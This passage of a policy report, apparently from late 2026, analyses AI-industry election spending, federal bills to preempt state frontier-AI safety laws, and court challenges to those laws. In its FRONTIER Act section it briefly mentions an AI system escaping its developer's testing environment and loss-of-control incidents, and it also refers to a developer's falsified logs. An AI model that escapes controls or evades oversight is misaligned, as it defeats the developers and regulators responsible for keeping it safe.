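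| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Mike Rogers (R) | Just over $1 million | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Susan Collins (R) | $810,000 | Collins lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Ashley Hinson (R) | $171,000 | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Roger Marshall (R) | $81,000 | Marshall lost |
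| Nebraska Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | $263,000 | Ricketts won |
| Alabama District 2 | Public First, for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | $960,000 | Marques lost in November |
| North Carolina District 1 | Leading the Future, for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, against her in November | $509,000 for; $612,000 against | Buckhout lost in November |
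| Colorado District 8 | Public First, against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back, for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | $600,000 against Evans; $977,000 for Rutinel | Rutinel won |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group. Guardrails Alliance and You Can Push Back are on the pro-regulation side.

Stan gives a higher figure for South Carolina, $4.8 million from two committees. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), one of them, Building the Future, spent $2.51 million, all of it for Graham. The tracker's fundraising figures stopped at 30 September, so on 1 December, four weeks after the election, it still listed no receipts for that committee and couldn't show who had funded the spending.

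Seven of the eight Republicans in the table with AI committee support lost, including one whom Public First had backed. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* reports that Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026), and a good year for Democrats explains these losses better than the candidates' views on frontier AI law. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own record doesn't fit that account very well.

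Voters did care about one AI issue, data centers. They rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan, and Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". But people who oppose data centers don't necessarily support laws requiring safety frameworks and incident reports.

Even a victory is often weak evidence of voters' views on AI, because the committees avoided the subject in their ads. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes a $372,000 campaign by Leading the Future's Republican arm for Chris Gober, who won his primary. The ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and didn't explicitly mention AI. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Illinois ads from AI and crypto groups promised Democratic voters a fight against Trump.

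OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

### Has the money changed state law?

Most of the spending that trackers have counted went to federal races. That makes sense for Leading the Future, since only Congress can pass the framework it wants. But the network also funded a committee backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, a state WYSU (2026) calls a hotspot in the state-level fight over AI regulation. There seems to be no national count of AI committees' wins and losses in races for state legislatures, which write the frontier laws.

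No state legislator appears to have said publicly that the spending changed a vote or a bill, though one who had backed down under pressure would have good reason not to admit it. The closest statement came in Lasher's victory speech, when he told the AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

The Bores race did not stop other states from advancing AI legislation either. Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, which includes audits, 13 days after the primary. The Massachusetts Senate voted for outside model evaluations less than three weeks later. If Leading the Future meant to frighten state lawmakers, it failed with those who were already furthest along in passing AI laws. It may have discouraged others from introducing bills, but that would be very hard to detect.

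The best evidence that the threat of election spending influenced state AI law comes from New York in late 2025. Governor Hochul proposed her rewrite of the RAISE Act the month after Leading the Future named Bores as a target. The timing is suggestive, but the industry was also lobbying her directly, and California's law already gave her a model that developers could accept. She might have made the same changes without that threat.

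## What has Washington tried in place of state law, and how did industry respond?

Since May 2025 Congress and the White House have tried repeatedly to override state AI laws, but none of the three frontier acts has been overridden. The early attempts would have removed state rules and replaced them with almost nothing. Since June 2026 the serious proposals in Congress have offered national safety rules in exchange for preemption. They have sponsors from both parties, but neither chamber had voted on one by early December.

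### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans made the first attempt to block state AI laws in a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025). LawAI, a research group that studies AI law, says the version the House passed in May 2025 would have covered virtually any rule on AI. California had not yet enacted SB 53, and under the moratorium the law would have been unenforceable from its first day.

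Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft urged the Senate to pass the moratorium, the Financial Times reported that June. OpenAI had asked the administration for preemption in March. Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a New York Times essay that a ten-year ban was too blunt and proposed a national transparency standard instead. State attorneys general from both parties also objected (Singer, 2025).

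Republicans put the ban in a budget reconciliation bill because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Everything in a reconciliation bill must affect federal spending or revenue, so senators rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. They also cut it to five years, exempted generally applicable laws and renamed it a "temporary pause". Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then withdrew her support for the compromise because she thought it did too little to protect children. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

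The opposition was narrower than that count suggests. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, attributes the defeat to how the sponsors had to draft the ban for reconciliation, and doubts that nearly every senator opposed the idea. After the deal collapsed, supporters had little to gain by voting for the ban. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort, promised to bring it back.

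### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025 Republicans circulated new language to block enforcement of state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House leaders hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which members of both parties are reluctant to vote down. But the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans needed some Democratic support, and they had no national safety rules to offer in return. Congress passed the bill without the language.

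President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), the order hit California hardest because the state had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and it is up to the courts to decide how much force this one has. SB 53 took effect on schedule, three weeks after Trump signed the order.

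The order also directed the White House science office to recommend a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws, according to *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026). The White House published its recommendations in March 2026, but they still needed votes in Congress to become law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to cosponsor a preemption bill.

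After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts said the model's hacking ability had persuaded her to support a bill, according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*. The administration was changing its position too. At the start of June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. On 12 June, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, leaves open whether that decision was wise, but thinks officials should not have had to improvise it from laws written for other purposes.

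### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. Much of it covers schools, jobs and research. Two more Democrats and two more Republicans joined them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the sponsors as writing that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

The draft would have preempted, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. It exempted laws of general application, common law remedies such as negligence suits, and laws on how people use or deploy AI, according to the Office of Rep.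 Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

Under this clause, a state could not have required a safety test before a model's release (Insurance Journal, 2026), but it could still have stopped landlords from using AI to screen tenants. The clause is much harder to apply to some other laws. If a state required chatbot companies to train their models not to encourage self-harm, a company could argue that the law regulates development, because the duty falls on training even though the harm comes from use.

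Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office named some of the laws it expected the draft to preempt. They included a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another on watermarking AI content. The office said the three frontier acts would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish between that and preemption.

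In exchange, the draft offered national versions of most of what the states require. Large frontier developers would have had to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, which matches California's deadline but is longer than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois chose. Fines could have reached $1 million a day, whereas the state acts set theirs per violation.

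The draft's audits would have gone further than any state's. CAISI would have licensed private auditors, which the draft called independent verification organizations. They would have checked whether a developer followed its framework, as auditors in Illinois will, and whether the framework itself was good enough. The company described earlier, which relied on a multiple-choice exam to assess biological weapons risk, would pass an Illinois audit but might well have failed this one.

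Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, mainly because Washington can write detailed rules and Illinois probably can't. Companies will pay the Illinois auditors, and he expects them to compete by being easy to work with unless a regulator sets standards. He also cites xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework so general that it reveals little. California can't demand a better one, but under the draft the Commerce Department could have set minimum standards.

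He still thought Congress should reject the draft as written. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure how courts would read it, and he doubted they would confine it to the frontier acts. The draft also left unclear what would happen to a developer that hired an auditor and then ignored the advice. It protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, although a company can do something very dangerous without breaking any law.

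Industry was divided over the bill. Insurance Journal reported praise from technology firms, while Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) listed industry groups among the opponents, along with civil society and labor groups. The split isn't surprising, since the bill combined what companies had wanted since 2025 with licensed auditors and daily fines. OpenAI had published its own blueprint two days earlier, asking Congress to write the three state acts into federal law.

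Safety groups mostly liked the draft's federal duties but opposed its preemption of state law. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and co-founded the pro-regulation election group Public First Action, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would stop states from responding to new harms. ARI was already running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

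That test is sensible, and Bullock's is similar. He predicts that most of the AI safety community would support, or at least tolerate, "one-to-one" preemption, in which states lose only the kinds of rule that Congress replaces.

House Democrats were wary of the draft, even the three who had joined it. Scott Peters of California called it an "encouraging first step" and asked to hear from the people affected, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*. Neither Trahan nor Obernolte appeared to have the backing of their party's leaders. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

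That June, negotiators in Washington also discussed preemption in exchange for a federal child safety law. Protecting children has support in both parties, so this deal might have won votes that rules on catastrophic risk could not. But unless Congress also wrote frontier rules, the deal would have freed developers from the state acts without giving them any new duties on catastrophic risk. Congress had passed no such deal by early December.

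### How the FRONTIER Act narrowed the trade

Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced a much shorter bill on 23 July, which Capitol Releases describes as the product of seven weeks of feedback. The preemption clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) no longer covers all AI development. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, all tied to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and evaluations, and incident reporting. States keep their power over the use of AI, the protection of minors and their own purchases of AI systems.

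The table compares the two texts. Entries with "probably" or "unclear" are inferences from the wording.

| State rule | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports in the three frontier acts | Fall for three years | Fall permanently |
| Outside model evaluations proposed in Massachusetts | Probably fall for three years, at least for tests before release | Fall permanently |
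| California's training data summaries | Fall for three years | Probably survive |
| California's watermarking law | Falls in part for three years | Probably survives |
| Whistleblower protection for frontier developers' staff | Unclear | Probably survives |
| Chatbot safeguards for children | Survive if they govern use and not training | Survive |
| A ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, as in SB 1047 | Falls for three years | Unclear |

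The last row is odd because the FRONTIER Act's list doesn't obviously cover a flat ban on releasing dangerous models, which isn't a disclosure rule, an audit or an incident report. The bill does stop a state from requiring outside approval before release. But a state might be able to forbid a release even though it couldn't ask for a safety report, which the sponsors can hardly have intended.

The word "new" could also let a state argue that its existing law survives because it imposes no new obligations. The sponsors clearly intend otherwise, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets. But the summary isn't part of the statute, and Congress could avoid a lawsuit by deleting the word.

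The federal duties come in tiers based on revenue and AI spending over the preceding three years. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending would have to publish a framework and hire a compliance auditor every year. This tier would cover a heavily funded lab with few customers, which the state acts mostly exempt until its annual revenue passes $500 million. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed assessor to judge, at least every six months, whether its precautions were adequate.

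The weakest part of the scheme is the bill's test for adequacy, which is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor would have to weigh something like faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death, with no agreed method for measuring either. Two honest assessors could easily disagree, and a developer convinced of its model's benefits could justify a great deal of risk.

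The bill improves on the state acts' incident rules by covering loss of control and theft of model weights even when nobody is hurt. It doesn't define loss of control, but an event like the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had no duty to report under SB 53, would very likely qualify. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that week as a reason for the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

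The developer with the falsified logs in the earlier example would file one report with the Commerce Department within 72 hours and none with the states. State attorneys general could opt in to receive copies and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could owe up to $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in New York. States could no longer write their own frontier rules in these areas, but they would have stronger rules to enforce.

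The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state has. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground by any other route. This would protect developers against another improvised order like the one on Fable 5, but it would also leave the decision in an emergency to one cabinet officer. Bullock wrote in July that the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally shown skepticism about AI safety concerns.

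Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, viewed the bill favorably. ARI welcomed the changes but objected that preemption would start immediately while the market for licensed assessors would take years to develop, that courts might apply the clause to laws that protect patients and consumers, and that the bill no longer had the three-year limit.

The strongest objection is about timing, and the bill's own deadlines support it. If the next Congress passed the same text and the president signed it on 1 July 2027, the states' framework and incident-reporting duties would end that day. The Commerce Department would then have until 28 December to open a channel for incident reports, and developers would have until 1 July 2028 to publish a framework and hire a compliance auditor. The first assessments of whether those frameworks were adequate might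 not start until the end of 2028 or later. Developers could keep publishing in the meantime, but no law would require them to for up to a year. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that keeps each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

Dropping the three-year limit is a harder trade-off. The limit would have given Congress a reason to return to the subject, and without it the country could be left with 2026's rules for a much more capable technology. But the bill takes far less from the states than the June draft did, and it comes close to the one-to-one exchange that Bullock recommended.

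LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and lists no action since. The bill will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic had privately sent its own draft bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico obtained it and described it on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of harm on the scale that the state acts call catastrophic. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, could be paid by labs, and would have 72 hours to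 report an imminent risk. The bill would also have preempted some state AI laws.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill made safety advocates furious, or "viscerally angry" in the words of *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. He thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

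The comparison mostly supports him, although both bills would let the government halt a model only when the danger is imminent. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its assessors need a license, which they can lose if their methods become obsolete or they lose their independence from the industry. Registration, as Politico described it, is a lower bar. A law that spells out when the government may block a model can also make releases harder to stop by ruling out other grounds. The FRONTIER Act does this too, for imminent catastrophic risks.

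Anthropic confirmed and defended the draft. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the draft turned proposals the company had promoted for months into legislative language and left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would settle for. That seems right, since busy congressional offices often start from text they are given. Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

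The leak also complicates Anthropic's reputation in the states. The company supports evaluations in Massachusetts that go beyond any law in force, but it also drafted a federal bill that would have overridden some state laws. These positions are compatible if Anthropic sees strict state laws as a stopgap until Congress acts. In that case the quality of the federal replacement matters a great deal, and safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft was poor.

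### The White House accord

The administration has meanwhile relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

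Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place. So the companies will choose auditors before anybody knows exactly what the auditors must check. The companies can revise the contracts later, but a firm that is good at checking paperwork may not be good at judging whether a safety team does its job.

The accord is voluntary and displaces no state law, which helps explain why companies that disagree about state law would all sign it. A company that misses the deadline breaks no law. If they keep their commitments, six large companies will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. Trade groups will then find it harder to argue, as they did about SB 315, that audits are premature because no auditors exist.

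### Who blocks what

Two groups keep stopping federal action, and each can do so without winning a majority.

The first group rejects preemption unless strong national rules come with it. It includes most Democrats in Congress, some Republicans who care about child safety or states' rights, attorneys general from both parties, and safety and consumer groups. This group defeated the moratorium and kept preemption out of the 2025 defense bill. Outside reconciliation, 41 senators can block a bill. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

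The second group, which resists strong national rules, has included the White House, Republicans who want light regulation, and much of the industry's lobby. It can block a bill with either 41 senators or a presidential veto, which only two-thirds of both chambers can override. The group is weaker than it was a year ago. OpenAI now asks for mandatory rules, and the administration, which once dismissed the risks, has ordered reviews of models. But the White House has so far chosen voluntary commitments over a statute, and it has not actively backed the FRONTIER Act.

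The obvious compromise is a bill that preempts state laws in exchange for federal rules, but some Democrats won't give up state laws that already work, and some Republicans won't accept licensed assessors and emergency orders. A concession that wins votes from one side can easily lose as many from the other. The narrower FRONTIER Act eased the Democratic objection but did little about the Republican one.

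The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Republicans are now very unlikely to pass preemption through reconciliation, as they tried to in 2025, because the majority party decides what goes into a reconciliation bill. Democrats still can't write the rules alone, since they need 60 senators for most bills and Trump's signature for all of them. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the state patchwork to stay in place but thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. A standard is possible if the president wants preemption badly enough to accept real duties in return. Democrats have less reason to hurry, because the state acts remain in force while they negotiate.

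The outgoing Congress has one obvious vehicle left for preempting state AI laws, the annual defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in its 8 December version, has nine divisions, including ones on water projects and forests. None of their titles mentions AI or state law, though a short preemption clause could still be in the last division, "Other Matters".

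## Can state laws be blocked without an act of Congress?

A court can block a state AI law without a new act of Congress if the law violates the US Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. The president and federal agencies can't repeal a state law, but they can sue, withhold federal money and write rules. By early December 2026 nobody appeared to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 in court. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued over three other state AI laws, with the Justice Department's support in two of the cases. No judge has yet held any of those laws invalid. The argument most likely to work against a frontier law is that it forces companies to speak.

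### Why an executive order displaces no state law

Preemption takes three forms, and each normally needs a federal law:

- **Express preemption:** Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. The FRONTIER Act contains such a clause, though Representative Trahan called in November for a version that would let more protective state laws stand, Broadband Breakfast reports.
- **Field preemption:** Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that courts conclude it left the states no room. The Supreme Court reached that conclusion about the registration of foreign nationals in *Arizona v. United States* (2012).
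- **Conflict preemption:** a company can't obey both the state and the federal law, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

None of these fits SB 53 today. Congress has passed no statute on the safety of frontier models, and a developer that publishes a safety framework breaks no federal law. CAISI's testing agreements don't help a challenger much either, because a company can comply with one and still file reports in California.

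President Trump's executive order of December 2025 can't take the place of an act of Congress, because an executive order only directs the federal government's own work, as Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* explains. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court wrote that the Constitution gives priority to federal laws, not to the "priorities or preferences of federal officers". Four days after Trump signed the order, Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

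The administration's best precedent is a foreign policy case, *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Second World War. No federal statute forbade the law, but five justices found that it interfered with agreements the president had reached with Germany, Austria and France over Holocaust claims. If a president signed an agreement with China on AI safety, the Justice Department could argue that California's disclosure rules interfered with it. But the December order isn't an agreement with another country, and the Court has since said that its cases on such agreements cover a narrow set of circumstances.

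### Interstate commerce after the pork case

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from this power a limit on the states, called the dormant Commerce Clause because it applies even when Congress has done nothing. A state law that discriminates against out-of-state businesses almost always fails. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike fails only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

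SB 53 should easily pass the discrimination test. It applies the same thresholds to a developer in San Francisco as to one in Seattle, and because most major developers operate in California, the law mainly burdens the state's own companies.

Critics of state AI laws tend to make the broader argument that one state may not in effect regulate the whole country. The Supreme Court removed most of that argument's legal force in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Producers argued that the ban would force farmers elsewhere to rebuild their barns. All nine justices agreed that such an effect is not enough to invalidate a law. A developer that adopts California's safety practices everywhere because it sells one product nationally is in much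 the same position as the farmers.

The justices' split over the *Pike* test gives challengers some hope. Five voted to dismiss the producers' claim, but one of them, Justice Barrett, agreed with the four dissenters that the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. She voted to dismiss because she thought judges could not weigh money against animal welfare. The same nine justices could have ruled differently on a law whose costs and benefits were easier to compare.

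The comparison is difficult for SB 53, but the law's costs look small. The highest estimate mentioned earlier for a federal reporting rule was about $815,500 per company per year. At that rate, eight companies would spend about $6.5 million a year. If SB 53 prevented only disasters that cost $1 billion, the bottom of its range for property damage, it would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of one by about 0.65 percentage points. Nobody can prove whether it does, and that uncertainty favors California because the challenger has to show that the burden is clearly excessive.

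The industry has a better argument in older cases about trucks and trains, which *Ross* did not overrule. Some of those cases struck down even-handed state rules because a vehicle crossing the country could not reasonably meet a different standard in each state. An AI model served over the internet also crosses state lines. But the comparison is weaker for the three frontier acts, because none of them requires a safeguard that another prohibits. It would be more persuasive against a ban on releasing risky models, like the one in SB 1047, because a developer can't easily withhold a model from one state's residents while offering it to everyone else.

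### Do safety frameworks count as compelled speech?

The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. When a state orders a company to publish information about its products, courts choose among three tests, and the choice often decides the case. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out the three tests.

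| Test | When it applies | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that isn't commercial | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law falls |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary | Uncertain |
| *Zauderer* | Required disclosure of facts that aren't controversial | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law survives |

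xAI is testing these rules against a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data. It sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI models. He then applied *Central Hudson* instead of the easier *Zauderer* test, since the Supreme Court has mostly used *Zauderer* for misleading advertisements.

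Bernal ruled for California but wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, though not a likelihood. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and filed its opening brief on 15 May, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

Sokhansanj (2026) warns in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that SB 53 and the RAISE Act would also be at risk if the Ninth Circuit accepted xAI's broadest arguments. xAI wants courts to limit *Zauderer* to preventing deception in advertising or to speech that proposes a sale, and a safety framework does neither. The same logic would threaten many financial, environmental and health disclosures, which gives judges a reason to be wary of it. The Knight First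 Amendment Institute argues in its *xAI v. Bonta* brief (2026) that AI transparency laws help people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens".

SB 53 is harder to defend than AB 2013 because it calls for judgments as well as facts. For example, the company described earlier tests for biological weapons risk with a multiple-choice exam. SB 53 might lead it to publish its model's score of 55%, which is a fact about a product, and its conclusion that the risk is therefore acceptable, which is an opinion on a question that experts dispute.

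The Ninth Circuit has been skeptical of laws that require opinions of this kind. In 2024 it blocked a California law that made online services report on risks to children, because the law required businesses to "opine on and mitigate" those risks. Those reports went to the attorney general, not the public, so SB 53's reports on internal use might be blocked even if they are kept confidential. The court also blocked a requirement that social media companies report on how they handle topics such as hate speech and misinformation. Other panels struck down cancer warnings about two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the danger.

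The closest comparison may be California's SB 261, a climate law that requires companies to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit stopped the state from enforcing it during an appeal (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted*, 2025). At the hearing in January 2026, the judges explored the difference between standardized data and the "judgment-driven narrative" that SB 261 can require (FBT Gibbons, *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument*). Catastrophic risk assessments for frontier AI also contain a good deal of such narrative.

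California would have a good argument that SB 53 is different. The cancer warnings made companies repeat the state's view of their products, whereas a developer can write in its SB 53 report that it considers the risk negligible. The children's law drew companies into judging other people's speech because it dealt with harmful content, while SB 53 mostly deals with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Ninth Circuit panel in the social media case also suggested that a state could require companies to disclose policies they already have, and a safety framework is largely a statement of such policies. SB 53 would probably survive if a court accepted that its disclosures were commercial speech, but it is much less certain that a court would accept that.

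Illinois has a separate problem because it requires developers to publish their audit results even when the auditor has found violations. Sokhansanj and Arnold notice that judges seem more cautious about disclosures that undercut a company's own message. The Massachusetts proposal partly avoids this problem because evaluators would publish their own findings.

The other two acts could survive even if California lost, because Ninth Circuit decisions don't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois. The appeals court that covers New York has also long applied *Zauderer* beyond deceptive advertising, so RAISE could be upheld even if a court had struck down nearly the same text in California, at least until the Supreme Court settled the disagreement.

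xAI also argues that AB 2013 takes its property by exposing trade secrets. That claim would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted the summaries AB 2013 requires, which makes it harder for xAI to show that publishing one destroys anything valuable.

### Can Washington withhold money?

The December order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a fund of about $42 billion that Congress created in 2021 to extend internet access. Those states would lose access to the money left over after they pay to build networks.

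Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), Congress may attach conditions to grants if it states them clearly and they relate to the program's purpose and don't coerce the states. Federal officials can't add conditions that Congress never authorized. The Ninth Circuit applied that principle in 2018 when it ruled against an earlier Trump order threatening the funding of cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers.

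The BEAD condition looks weak on clarity and authority, because the 2021 statute doesn't mention state AI laws. The administration can argue that the program gives officials some discretion over the remaining funds, and that AI services depend on the networks it pays for. But a rule about reporting the theft of model weights has very little to do with bringing broadband to rural homes.

The administration would probably pass only one part of the test, coercion, and only because the sum is small. In *Dole* the Supreme Court allowed a threat to withhold 5% of a state's highway money. In 2012 it rejected a threat to withhold Medicaid funds worth more than 10% of a typical state's budget. California's entire BEAD allocation was about $1.9 billion, a one-time sum equal to roughly 0.6% of a year's state spending. A state can afford to refuse that, and its AI law would stay in force even if it lost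 the money.

By mid-June 2026 the White House had given no sign of withholding money under the order, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Associated Press, ABC News, 2026). The threat could still influence a poorer state that has a large rural population and hasn't yet passed a law.

### What can the FTC and FCC do?

A federal agency's regulation can preempt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. Courts decide for themselves how far that power extends, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that they should not defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

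On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. The draft treats Colorado's AI Act and similar laws as implicitly overridden wherever they conflict with federal regulation, Broadband Breakfast reports. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. This is slightly too broad, because an FTC regulation issued under proper authority can override a conflicting state rule. But a policy statement, unlike a regulation, only tells the public how the agency reads the law, and a judge is free to disagree.

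The FTC's theory also has little to do with SB 53. The December order asked the commission to explain when a state law that makes AI models alter truthful answers would require deception that federal law forbids. SB 53 doesn't regulate a model's answers, and it prohibits developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, which fits the FTC's mission.

The order told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This instruction was more relevant to the frontier acts because such a standard could displace their requirements to publish frameworks and report incidents. The FCC doesn't appear to have adopted one.

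The FCC would struggle to show that Congress gave it power over the safety of AI models. It regulates interstate communication by wire and radio, and a chatbot's answers travel over wires, but so does almost everything else online. Courts have limited the FCC's power even over internet providers. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the commission couldn't stop states from passing their own net neutrality rules, which govern how internet providers treat traffic, after it had said it lacked the power to make such rules itself. Another appeals court ruled in 2025 that the FCC lacks authority to impose net neutrality.

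### What the litigation task force and xAI have done

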